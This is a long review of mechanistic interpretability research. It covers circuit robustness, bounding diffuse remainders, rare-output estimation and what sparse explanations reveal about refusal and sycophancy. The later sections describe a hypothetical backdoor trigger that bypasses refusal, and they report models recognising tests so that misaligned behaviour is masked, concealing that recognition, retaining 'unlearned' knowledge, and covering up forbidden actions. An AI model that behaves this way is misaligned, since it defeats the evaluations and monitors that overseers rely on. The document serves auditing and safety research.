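The circuit for years is more robust, and its top answer matches the model's even in its ten worst pairs. The largest divergences arise when the clean prompt has a late year, such as 1694, and the corrupted one ends in 01. Only five two-digit endings can follow 94, while nearly all can follow 01, so the replaced signals pull the circuit toward a much broader range of answers. According to uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, this failure was predictable, unlike those of the other two circuits.

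### How harsh the test should be

Mixing all the pairs is a harsher test than the one these circuits were designed for. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend it on the grounds that the published IOI explanation gives no role to the place or the object, so changing them should do no harm. Later experiments by Zhang and colleagues show that the object does affect which name GPT-2 small predicts. The harsher test is therefore a fair test of the explanation, which wrongly implies that the object is irrelevant, but a less fair test of the circuit, because it gives the circuit misleading information about the object that the intact model never receives.

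The original pairing removes this difficulty. On IOI, it reduces the mean divergence by a factor of nearly nine but the maximum by only 40 percent. The worst pair is then 15 standard deviations above the mean, compared with fewer than 6 when any pairing is allowed. In each of the ten worst prompts listed for this test, the model gives the right name and the circuit confidently repeats the subject. The circuit for years, by contrast, has a maximum divergence of only 0.60.

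A worst-case test can still be too strict. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes theoretical models that hold more circuits than neurons, so each inactive circuit adds a little noise. Normally the total noise stays small because the positive and negative parts roughly cancel. An adversary who may ablate anything could change the output greatly by removing only the circuits with negative noise, even though those circuits were inactive. The proposed remedy is to penalize ablations that disrupt the output on many inputs and tolerate those tuned to a single input.

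By that standard, the docstring failures are serious. Seven of the ten worst pairs under free pairing share one corrupted prompt, which has an argument called "file". In most of them the circuit outputs "file", although that name doesn't appear in the clean prompt. The same replacement causes errors on several unrelated prompts, which suggests that the circuit has a systematic omission.

Unusual inputs don't always require a separate mechanism. Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that models use a different computation to copy rare words than to copy common ones. As a control, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and their method detected the separate computations. But in the main experiment, the smallest accuracy difference it could reliably detect was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-2 small's entire error rate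 on IOI is below 1 percent, so a similar comparison of averages could miss a mechanism that acts only on errors.

Sampling from a template also provides little evidence about sentences outside it. Wu and colleagues found two groups of templates for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small whose circuits shared almost no edges. Since different edges can perform the same computation, the small overlap doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ. In one case, however, they patched a circuit found on one sentence into another to encourage a plural verb, and the model favored a singular verb.

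A newer approach uses a proof instead of sampled prompts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calls a circuit input-robust if its output stays within a chosen distance of the model's output for every input in a continuous region, such as all small changes to a set of examples. Proving this rules out rare exceptions inside the region, which sampling cannot do. The proof applies to one fixed set of replacement signals and does not cover inputs outside the region.

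## Many small contributions: when the remainder matters and how to bound it

Some of the errors that the enlarged IOI circuit still misses may come from many small contributions instead of a few strong ones. Thousands of edges that are each too weak to matter alone can matter together, depending on how often they push in the same direction.

### How weak edges add up

Suppose a circuit leaves out 10,000 edges, each of which raises or lowers the logit difference by 0.001. The model's answer flips if together they lower it by 1, which is a thousand times the effect of a single edge.

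If each edge is equally likely to raise or lower the logit difference, independently of the others, most of the effects cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1. If every edge lowers the logit difference, it falls by 10. If 5,500 edges lower it and 4,500 raise it, it falls by 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, which is enough to flip the answer.

Independent edges would almost never produce a 55/45 split. The number of edges that lower the logit difference would have a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 50, so 5,500 is ten standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability of about 10⁻²³. The danger therefore comes from inputs that push many weak edges in the same direction.

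Very little correlation is enough. If every pair of edges has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total is

0.001 × √[10,000 × (1 + 9,999ρ)]

| Correlation between edges | Typical total | Standard deviations needed to flip the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 0.14 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1 |

A researcher would need about 40,000 prompts to tell a correlation of 0.01 from zero by looking at two edges at a time. Measuring the edges' total contribution takes far fewer prompts, because the total varies ten times as much as it would if the edges were independent.

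Correlation that appears only on rare inputs is harder to find. Suppose the edges are independent on 999 prompts in 1,000, but on the remaining prompt each edge has a 55 percent chance of lowering the logit difference. Over all prompts, the standard deviation of the total rises only from 0.100 to 0.105. But on the rare prompts the answer flips about half the time, and an attacker who finds such prompts can use them repeatedly.

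The same problem affects any attempt to judge a network by its parts. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an essay by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of checking a model for deception one neuron at a time. No single neuron can be deceptive, so every model would pass. The essay concludes that the parts of an explanation need to be independent of one another as well as individually harmless.

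### Three kinds of remainder

The remainder can matter in at least three ways. It may be diffuse and always active, with many weak edges that contribute on most prompts. It may be concentrated but rarely active, like a head that has a strong effect only when the prompt mentions a certain object. Or it may be redundant, like the backup name movers, which do little until something disables the heads they back up. Each kind calls for a different test:

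| Remainder | Test that can miss it | Test that can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuse and always active | Ablating components one at a time | Ablating large random groups |
| Concentrated but rarely active | Averaging over ordinary prompts | Scoring individual prompts, with error agreement or high percentiles |
| Redundant | Ablating the remainder and keeping the circuit | Ablating the circuit and keeping the remainder |

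When the remainder is diffuse, ablating groups of different sizes can also show whether the edges all push the same way. Doubling the number of ablated edges doubles the effect if they do, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if their directions are independent.

A remainder can be both diffuse and rarely dangerous, like the 10,000 edges that line up on one prompt in 1,000. Only ablating large groups of these edges on those rare prompts would reveal the problem. Ablating large groups on ordinary prompts would show a harmless total of about 0.1, and ablating single edges on the rare prompts would show nothing unusual.

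### Patching random subsets

Large models have too many components to test individually. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, a prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion neuron activations. Researchers can estimate every component's effect at once with attribution patching, the version of EAP that scores nodes instead of edges, but this method can miss important nodes.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in _AtP*_, identified two common causes of underestimated effects. First, when a head's attention is fixed almost entirely on one token, a tiny change to its query or key has little effect, even though a larger change could redirect it. Second, when a node's direct effect nearly cancels its effect through later layers, a small error in estimating either one can make the total look far too small. They fixed the first problem by recomputing the attention weights and reduced the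 second by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time.

Even with both changes, the search can still miss nodes, so they also developed a diagnostic. It sets aside the highest-scoring nodes, such as the top 1,024, and patches random subsets of the others. Each remaining node's estimated effect is the average effect of the subsets that include it minus the average effect of those that don't. If these averages are 0.52 and 0.50, the estimate is 0.02. A statistical test then gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any node the search missed.

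Kramár and colleagues tested their methods on models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one case, attribution patching had missed an important node, and the diagnostic found it fairly early. In another, there was no such node, and the upper limit kept falling as they tested more subsets.

The diagnostic assumes that the effects of nodes roughly add up. It also averages over prompts, so a node that responds to only one name in the IOI prompts can look unimportant. Kramár and colleagues saw a few such nodes.

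The upper limit also applies to each node separately. All 10,000 components in the earlier example would pass a test that no omitted node has an effect above 0.002, although their total effect could be as high as 10. But the same experiment also measures the combined effect of every subset it ablates, which is the information needed to assess a diffuse remainder. Ablating a random half of the 10,000 components would typically change the logit difference by 0.07 if the directions of their effects were random, 0.5 if they were split 55/45, and 5 if they were all the same. Reporting these combined effects for each prompt would take almost no extra computation.

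### How many prompts a percentile needs

Another approach is to measure how far the circuit's output diverges from the model's, without considering the individual components. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many prompts are needed to put an upper bound on a high percentile of this divergence, such as the value that 99 percent of prompts stay below.

A sample's 99th percentile could fall below the true one by chance, so they add a slack of 0.005 and use the sample's 99.5th percentile. For 95 percent confidence in the bound, they need 1,049 independent samples and take the sixth-largest divergence as the bound. About ten samples should lie above the true 99th percentile. The bound is too low only if five or fewer do, which happens about 5 percent of the time.

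This number doesn't depend on the size of the model or the shape of the distribution, so the method works for any model that researchers can run a thousand times. Raising the confidence to 99 percent takes 1,736 samples. For each task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested a million pairs, but they built them from only 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts, so the pairs were not independent. They suggest counting the pairs as 1,000 samples, which gives 93 percent confidence for the 99th percentile.

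A bound on the 99th percentile doesn't limit how badly a circuit does on the worst 1 percent of prompts. GPT-2 small gets about 0.9 percent of IOI prompts wrong, so a circuit could fail badly on all of them and still have a low 99th percentile. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9 percent confidence and a slack of 0.0005 takes 31,236 samples. Sampling becomes impractical for much rarer failures. If *n* random prompts produce no failures, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so showing that it is below one in a billion would take about three billion prompts without a failure.

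### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for ways to estimate these probabilities with far fewer runs than ordinary sampling needs. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and random prompts of eight types, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or unrelated English words. For each type, they picked tokens that the model ranked first on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 prompts. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs, but allowed each estimation method only the equivalent of 65,536. With that budget, ordinary sampling would usually find no prompt on which the token ranked first, and so would estimate its probability as zero.

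One approach, importance sampling, draws prompts from a different distribution that makes the rare output more likely, then corrects for the change. A prompt that is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution counts a thousandth as much. Wu and Hilton tested two versions, both of which used gradients to find tokens that raise the target token's logit.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find a prompt that produces the output. The main version records the model's final activations on random prompts and splits each one into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 samples yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

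Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But it fails when nobody can find a prompt that produces the output. For example, if a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that produces a given hash would be infeasible, even though the hash's probability would be easy to estimate.

Like the calculation for weak edges, activation extrapolation has the weakness of treating uncorrelated parts as independent. Two quantities can be uncorrelated overall and still take extreme values together. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this assumption mainly leads to overestimates for rare events. Their alternative breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For instance, a probability of one in a billion is the product of nine probabilities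 of one in ten. The method starts with a set of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, replaces the rest with varied copies of those it kept, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each step.

When Parulekar and Liu penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the strongest alternative in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in the two-layer model. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, the older extrapolation method could do better because it tended to overestimate. Penalizing underestimates more heavily may be right when the rare event is a catastrophe. Their method can also err because it draws activations from a fitted distribution that may not match the real one.

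These methods could also estimate how often the remainder changes the model's answer. Wu and Hilton define the problem for any yes-or-no property of an output, so the rare event could be a disagreement between a circuit and the full model. However, both papers test only the probability of single tokens, and Wu and Hilton draw the tokens in each prompt independently, which makes their prompts very unlike real text.

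### Proofs that assume the worst

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on their accuracy over all possible inputs. The basic idea, called pessimal ablation, is to give the unexplained parts whatever values would hurt the model most, instead of zeros or averages. If the model still answers correctly, the unexplained parts can't change the answer.

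The models read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They have one layer with a single attention head and no MLP block. The head attends much more strongly to larger numbers, with each increase of 1 multiplying the attention by about 3.4, and copies the number it attends to. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such models and compared proofs that relied on this explanation to different degrees:

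| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation to avoid checking triples of numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without accounting for how some terms vary together | 34.9% | 2 million |

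The last two rows show how much looser a bound becomes when we don't know how the parts combine. Suppose two parts of a model can each lower the right answer's logit by 3, but never on the same input. The worst case is a drop of 3, but a proof that bounds each part separately can only guarantee that the drop is at most 6.

Worst-case bounds loosen quickly when there are many small errors. One matrix in these models determines how strongly each number attends to every other. A single pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, dominates this matrix, so replacing the matrix with that pattern introduces little error. But the matrix is a product of several others. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of those separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting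 guarantee worthless.

For example, the effects of the 10,000 weak edges typically total 0.1 if they are independent, but a proof that uses no information about their directions has to allow for a total of 10. The ratio between these totals is the square root of the number of edges, so a million edges would give a ratio of 1,000. A large model has far more edges than that, and a worst-case proof would need to show why their effects don't line up.

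*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) takes a more positive view of the same sensitivity. It recommends compact proofs for grading mechanistic explanations, because a better explanation should give a tighter guarantee with a shorter proof. In the experiments by Gross and colleagues, proofs of similar length gave tighter bounds for models that fitted the explanation more closely. The researchers left larger models and models with MLP blocks to future work.

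A proof could also cover most inputs and leave the rest to sampling. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) does this for ordinary computer programs. In one example, a program can fail only if its input is at least 50, which happens 0.57 percent of the time. A single automated proof covers all smaller inputs, and sampling only from the rest makes each sample about 176 times as informative. On programs whose rare failures were concentrated in certain regions of inputs, the combined method needed up to 100 times fewer runs than sampling alone. For a circuit, this would mean proving that it matches the model on some regions of inputs and sampling from the rest, but Ray and Thakkar did not test neural networks.

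### Estimates from the weights alone

The Alignment Research Center is looking for a method between sampling, which can miss rare events, and proof, which must cover the worst case. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so seeing it once would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knew this structure could instead estimate each condition separately, with about three million samples in total. This estimate needs good evidence that the conditions are independent, because if they always occurred together, the real probability would be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher.

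*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that tracks these dependencies. The method starts with a known distribution of inputs and estimates, layer by layer, each neuron's mean and how the neurons vary together. Versions that use more compute also track joint variation among three or four neurons at a time. The method uses the network's weights but never runs the network on an input.

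The researchers tested the method on MLPs with random weights and hidden layers of up to 256 neurons. For the same amount of computation, the best versions had an average squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower with four. They also estimated how often an output neuron's input would exceed a high threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the method had a relative error below 30 percent for events with a probability of about two in a million, which that many samples would usually miss entirely.

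The advantage shrinks with depth, and with eight hidden layers the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Later in 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a contest to improve on these results. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* lists prizes of at least $100,000. The contest begins with random networks, though AIcrowd describes trained networks as the ultimate goal.

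The difference between random and trained networks matters for weak edges. In a wide random network, the correlation between two neurons is usually small, and the method relies on this to ignore most higher-order terms. Training can create larger, structured correlations because it adjusts all the weights toward the same objective. ARC hopes to record this structure as it forms during training and use it to correct the estimates. In 2025 it reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. But *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial example of finding such structure and using it in an estimate.

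## Safety-relevant behavior: what sparse explanations have and have not captured

Developers already use partial explanations when they audit models before release, although nobody can yet bound everything the remainder of a large model might do. An argument from such an explanation to a claim of safety would go like this:

1. The circuit reproduces the behavior on test inputs.
2. The remainder contributes little on average.
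3. Whatever contributes little on average contributes little on each input that matters.
4. So checking the circuit is enough.

For example, an auditor might want to know whether a model reliably refuses dangerous requests. The auditor would find the refusal circuit, confirm that it works alone and that the rest of the model has little effect on a typical request, and then inspect only the circuit.

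### From the typical request to the unusual one

An experiment can show whether a circuit reproduces a behavior, but the result needs a control. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, it found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that interpretability has the same problem. Even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Running the same search on an untrained network and comparing the circuit with random circuits of the same size both help guard against this.

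Faithfulness and removal tests measure the remainder's average contribution, and some circuits do well on both.

Evidence about averages can't establish what happens on each input, however good it is. Let *r*(*x*) be the amount by which the remainder changes the logit difference on input *x*. A good faithfulness score may only mean that large positive and negative values of *r*(*x*) cancel. Suppose we know something stronger, that the average size of *r*(*x*), ignoring its sign, is 0.01. Markov's inequality then gives

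share of inputs where |*r*(*x*)| ≥ *t* ≤ (average of |*r*(*x*)|) / *t*

If a change of 1 is enough to turn a refusal into an answer, the remainder could do this on up to 0.01 / 1, or 1 percent, of inputs. For a model that receives ten million requests a day, that is up to 100,000 a day. The 1 percent limit assumes that requests come from the same distribution as the test inputs, but an attacker can search for requests on which the remainder has the largest effect.

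A planted trigger, or backdoor, is the extreme case. Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests unless they contain a certain code word, which a single neuron detects. The neuron outputs zero on every prompt without the word, so it adds nothing to the average, and a search on ordinary prompts will leave it out of the circuit. The circuit can match the model on every test prompt, and removing the circuit can eliminate refusal completely. These are the best possible average results, but the model is still unsafe because it complies with dangerous requests that contain the code word.

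Researchers can test the circuit on each dangerous input they can list. For dangerous inputs that nobody has thought of, they can only infer the result from an average, which doesn't support that inference.

In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (November 2026) make a related distinction between sufficiency and completeness. They score sufficiency by how much of the behavior survives when only the circuit is active, and completeness by how much of the behavior the identified components account for. One of their completeness measures, behavioral coverage, is the share of prompts on which ablating the components has at least a minimum effect. They point out that components outside a circuit may handle edge cases even when the circuit contains the main mechanism.

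Coverage is better suited to safety than an average effect because it counts prompts individually, and the survey recommends studying the prompts that the components don't cover. But coverage checks only whether the circuit matters on each prompt, so it can miss other parts of the model that also matter. In the backdoor example, the refusal circuit could matter on every ordinary prompt and have 100 percent coverage. Error agreement is a more direct test because it compares the circuit's answers with the model's on prompts where the model fails.

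The circuit also has to be small enough for a person to read. A person can inspect nine edges that determine which quotation mark a model outputs, but the circuits for safety-relevant behavior have been much larger.

### One refusal direction or several

Researchers have studied refusal more closely in this way than any other safety behavior. Much of the work starts from a 2024 result by Arditi and colleagues, who averaged a model's residual stream over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, then took the difference to get a direction in activation space. Removing the stream's component along this direction made models refuse fewer harmful requests, and strengthening that component made them refuse harmless ones.

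*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* contains some of the best evidence that refusal can be sparse. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit of 699 of the 260,956 candidate edges (0.27 percent) was enough to rebuild 98.8 percent of the refusal component at a chosen layer after an intervention had removed it throughout the network. In another test, ablating a larger set of 3,000 edges turned a strong preference for refusing into a strong preference for answering. Restoring only the refusal component, a single number at each token, reversed 94 percent of that change.

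This circuit shows how the model rebuilds the component after an artificial intervention. The paper acknowledges that it may not show how a harmful request produces the component in the first place.

A circuit for the whole route from prompt to answer had to be much larger. The most efficient one had 10,699 edges and a faithfulness of 85.6 percent, just above the paper's threshold of 85. The full model refused 63 of 64 harmful prompts. With only the circuit working normally, it refused 58, so it no longer refused at least five of those 63. A circuit of the same size from a more conventional search had a faithfulness of 71.1 percent and refused only 33.

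These failures are less dangerous than the opposite kind, because the full model is safer than its circuit. But they show that something outside the circuit determines the outcome on particular prompts, and an auditor who examined only the circuit would not know what it was. The sample is also small. Even if the circuit had matched the model on all 64 prompts, the true failure rate could still have been nearly 5 percent.

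Other models don't fit the single-direction account as well. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tried three candidate directions in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The best one that left the model's writing coherent changed only 4 percent of refusals on new requests. Another eliminated 88 percent of refusals, but only by making the text incoherent. The paper concludes that refusal in this model is distributed.

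In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) explain part of the disagreement by separating the reasons for refusing. They extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are hateful or criminal, that the model can't carry out, or that lack necessary information. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular. Yet strengthening any of them had about the same effect of making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests.

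By contrast, removing the direction for safety refusals largely eliminated those refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Removing a direction averaged over all 11 kinds of refusal suppressed refusal much more broadly. Refusal therefore has something like a common control with several mechanisms behind it, and an explanation built on one kind of refusal leaves out part of what drives the others.

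The mechanisms may also affect how a model refuses. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits the refusal direction in Gemma 2 9B into two parts. Strengthening one produces warnings about dangerous content, and strengthening the other produces deflections about the model itself. Their effects begin at different depths, which is hard to see if we measure only whether the model refused.

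Refusals of different kinds of harm have more in common. For Llama 3.1 8B, *C-ΔΘ* (2026) built a separate circuit for each of five categories of harm by keeping the 20 percent of MLP output channels with the highest attribution. By the measure that Li and Subramani used, the overlap between two of these circuits averaged 0.57, compared with 0.11 expected for two random selections of the same size. At that average, two circuits share about 73 percent of their channels.

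The paper takes this as evidence of a largely shared refusal mechanism. But Li and Subramani, using the same attribution method on larger nodes, found an overlap of 0.56 between circuits for unrelated tasks. The refusal circuits may therefore share some components that the model uses for every task. Comparing them with the circuit for a task unrelated to refusal would help to settle this. The 20 percent figure also isn't evidence that refusal is sparse, because the researchers chose it in advance.

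Estimates of sparsity vary widely with the units counted and the effect being explained. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) reports that 28 to 48 percent of the components before the point of intervention are enough to produce 88 to 101 percent of the effect of steering refusal. The paper calls this sparse, but an auditor would still have to understand between a quarter and half of those components.

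A circuit for one output token may also not show how a refusal develops. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model in which each token passes through only some of the network's parts. Strengthening an early signal of harmfulness briefly made refusal more likely, but the effect faded within about two layers and never reached the output. Sustaining the same signal throughout the response did produce a refusal, so an explanation of the first token alone would have made the signal seem to have no effect.

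### Controlling a behavior without explaining it

A small circuit for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the truth, can be misleading. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* found a direction in the same Qwen model that reduces sycophancy, and a circuit of 2,998 edges that carries the direction's effect to the output. The full intervention lowered the model's sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7, and letting the direction act only through the circuit lowered it to 39.4, so the circuit explains nearly all of the intervention's effect.

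It is a poor explanation of sycophancy. When instructions, rather than an intervention, made the model more or less sycophantic, changing only the component along this direction removed 30 percent of the difference. Changing everything else at that layer removed 49 percent. Circuits for the effect of the instructions themselves also had to be far larger:

| Circuit | Edges | Faithfulness | Necessity |
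|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, prompt to output | 21,605 | 86.5% | 99.1% |
| Sycophancy, prompt to output | 9,776 | 16.9% | 101.1% |
| Sycophancy, prompt to output | 99,979 | 76.8% | 100.2% |

The edge counts for refusal and sycophancy aren't strictly comparable, because the refusal test removed a direction while the sycophancy test changed the instructions. The two sycophancy circuits are comparable, though. Removing the smaller one eliminates the whole effect, but that circuit alone reproduces only a sixth of it. An auditor who tested only whether the smaller circuit was necessary would think it was the complete mechanism.

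Something similar happens when models report on their own internal states, which would help people check whether a model is honest. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) added a signal for a concept such as "bread" to the activations of Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The paper traced the model's ability to notice to a two-stage circuit, in which features just after the injection respond to the disturbance and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "No".

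No single direction accounts for this ability either. The researchers took concepts that the model usually noticed and ones it usually missed, and swapped their components along the direction that best separated the two groups' averages. If that direction fully explained the ability, the groups' detection rates should have switched too. The swap lowered detection of the usually noticed concepts from 66 to 39 percent, and swapping everything except that component lowered it to 44 percent, so both parts of the signal matter about equally.

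Removing the refusal direction raised the detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 percent at a lower injection strength, and the false alarm rate from zero to 7.3 percent. The researchers suggest that training models to refuse also taught them to deny having thoughts. Checking a refusal circuit found on harmful requests would not reveal this effect or what else the same direction does.

### Hidden objectives and planted triggers

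Partial explanations have succeeded most clearly at finding problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly fallen to zero because the model often recognized that it was being tested and chose the most ethical action. When Anthropic's researchers weakened this awareness by subtracting a single direction, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

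This tiny explanation was enough to show that the tests had failed. However, it could not be used to measure the true rate of misalignment, because subtracting the direction only partly removed the model's awareness.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. AI agents given this tool also did better than agents with other tools at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned.

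The method also leaves a remainder, the part that the second copy can't rebuild from the text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their main findings with independent methods. The descriptions indicate what a model represents at a particular moment, but they don't identify a circuit for concealment that someone could test by ablating the rest of the model.

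Individual neurons have also helped with audits. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied models that researchers had deliberately trained to have backdoors or other hidden behaviors. Comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the original model helped an auditor find what the extra training had added. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

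These audits were easier than the problem that worries safety researchers most. The hidden behavior was known to exist, and the auditor had a version of the model without it. If a harmful objective develops gradually during a model's main training, there may be no version without it for comparison.

Shone and Dunlap also found a realistic example of a mechanism that looks absent on ordinary tests. They examined models that had undergone "unlearning" meant to erase hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Average accuracy on questions about the subject had fallen, but most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and some seemed to work much like a backdoor.

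An explanation can fail on an unusual input even when the model's safeguard works, as Anthropic's researchers found with the request in scrambled letters. The DeepMind team had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable sparse autoencoder features would be more reliable on unfamiliar inputs than an ordinary classifier, but this mostly turned out to be false.

### The case for partial explanations

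The DeepMind team, led by Neel Nanda, argues that even incomplete explanations are worth having. In its essay, the team attributes the field's practical successes to "highly-incomplete but useful understanding of models" and says near-complete reverse engineering is still far out of reach. The team now judges its work by measurable tasks, such as suppressing a model's awareness of being tested, because researchers can easily mislead themselves about whether they understand something.

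*Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as saying that he sees no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarizes his view as "the most ambitious vision" of mechanistic interpretability being "probably dead".

Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, has moved in the same direction. The team used to focus on fully explaining how networks work by breaking them into interpretable parts, but it now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, December 3, 2026).

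Lindsey argues in part that understanding models is urgent, because Claude and other AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. A model's written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

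Lindsey adds that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. An incomplete monitor can still be useful, because any problem it catches might otherwise have gone unnoticed. Detecting no problem is much weaker evidence than detecting one, since a problem may lie in whatever the monitor fails to capture.

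### The case for fuller coverage

Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on such incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. The Alignment Research Center's work on estimating rare events starts from a similar concern.

Both this position and Nanda's accept that current explanations can't rule out rare failures. They differ mainly over whether anyone should expect to do better. Some critics think researchers who take the pragmatic approach give up too early. One commenter on the DeepMind essay objects that nobody could have planned the most important scientific breakthroughs around their practical benefits, and that judging research by its near-term benefits will steer people away from such breakthroughs. Another replies that most progress comes from modest improvements, which can reduce risk substantially without solving the whole problem.

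*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a tool that turns activations into text can invent the thoughts it is supposed to detect, and that a reader can't trace which part of the activation produced the description. Checking the result with other methods, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did, reduces this risk in a case study, but it would be harder to do for every alert from a continuously running monitor.

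In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that fuller understanding is within reach and that neurons are far more readable than the field came to believe. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, about 90 percent had one main function, another 7 percent had two related ones, and about 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

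If these figures hold up, they remove one of the main obstacles to explaining a whole model. But Cammarata notes that they depend heavily on how many of a neuron's weak activations are counted, and many small contributions would come from weak activations. Knowing what each neuron responds to also doesn't reveal what thousands of them do together. The trigger in the backdoor example needed only one neuron, and in a model with a million neurons, an unexplained 2 percent would be 20,000 neurons.
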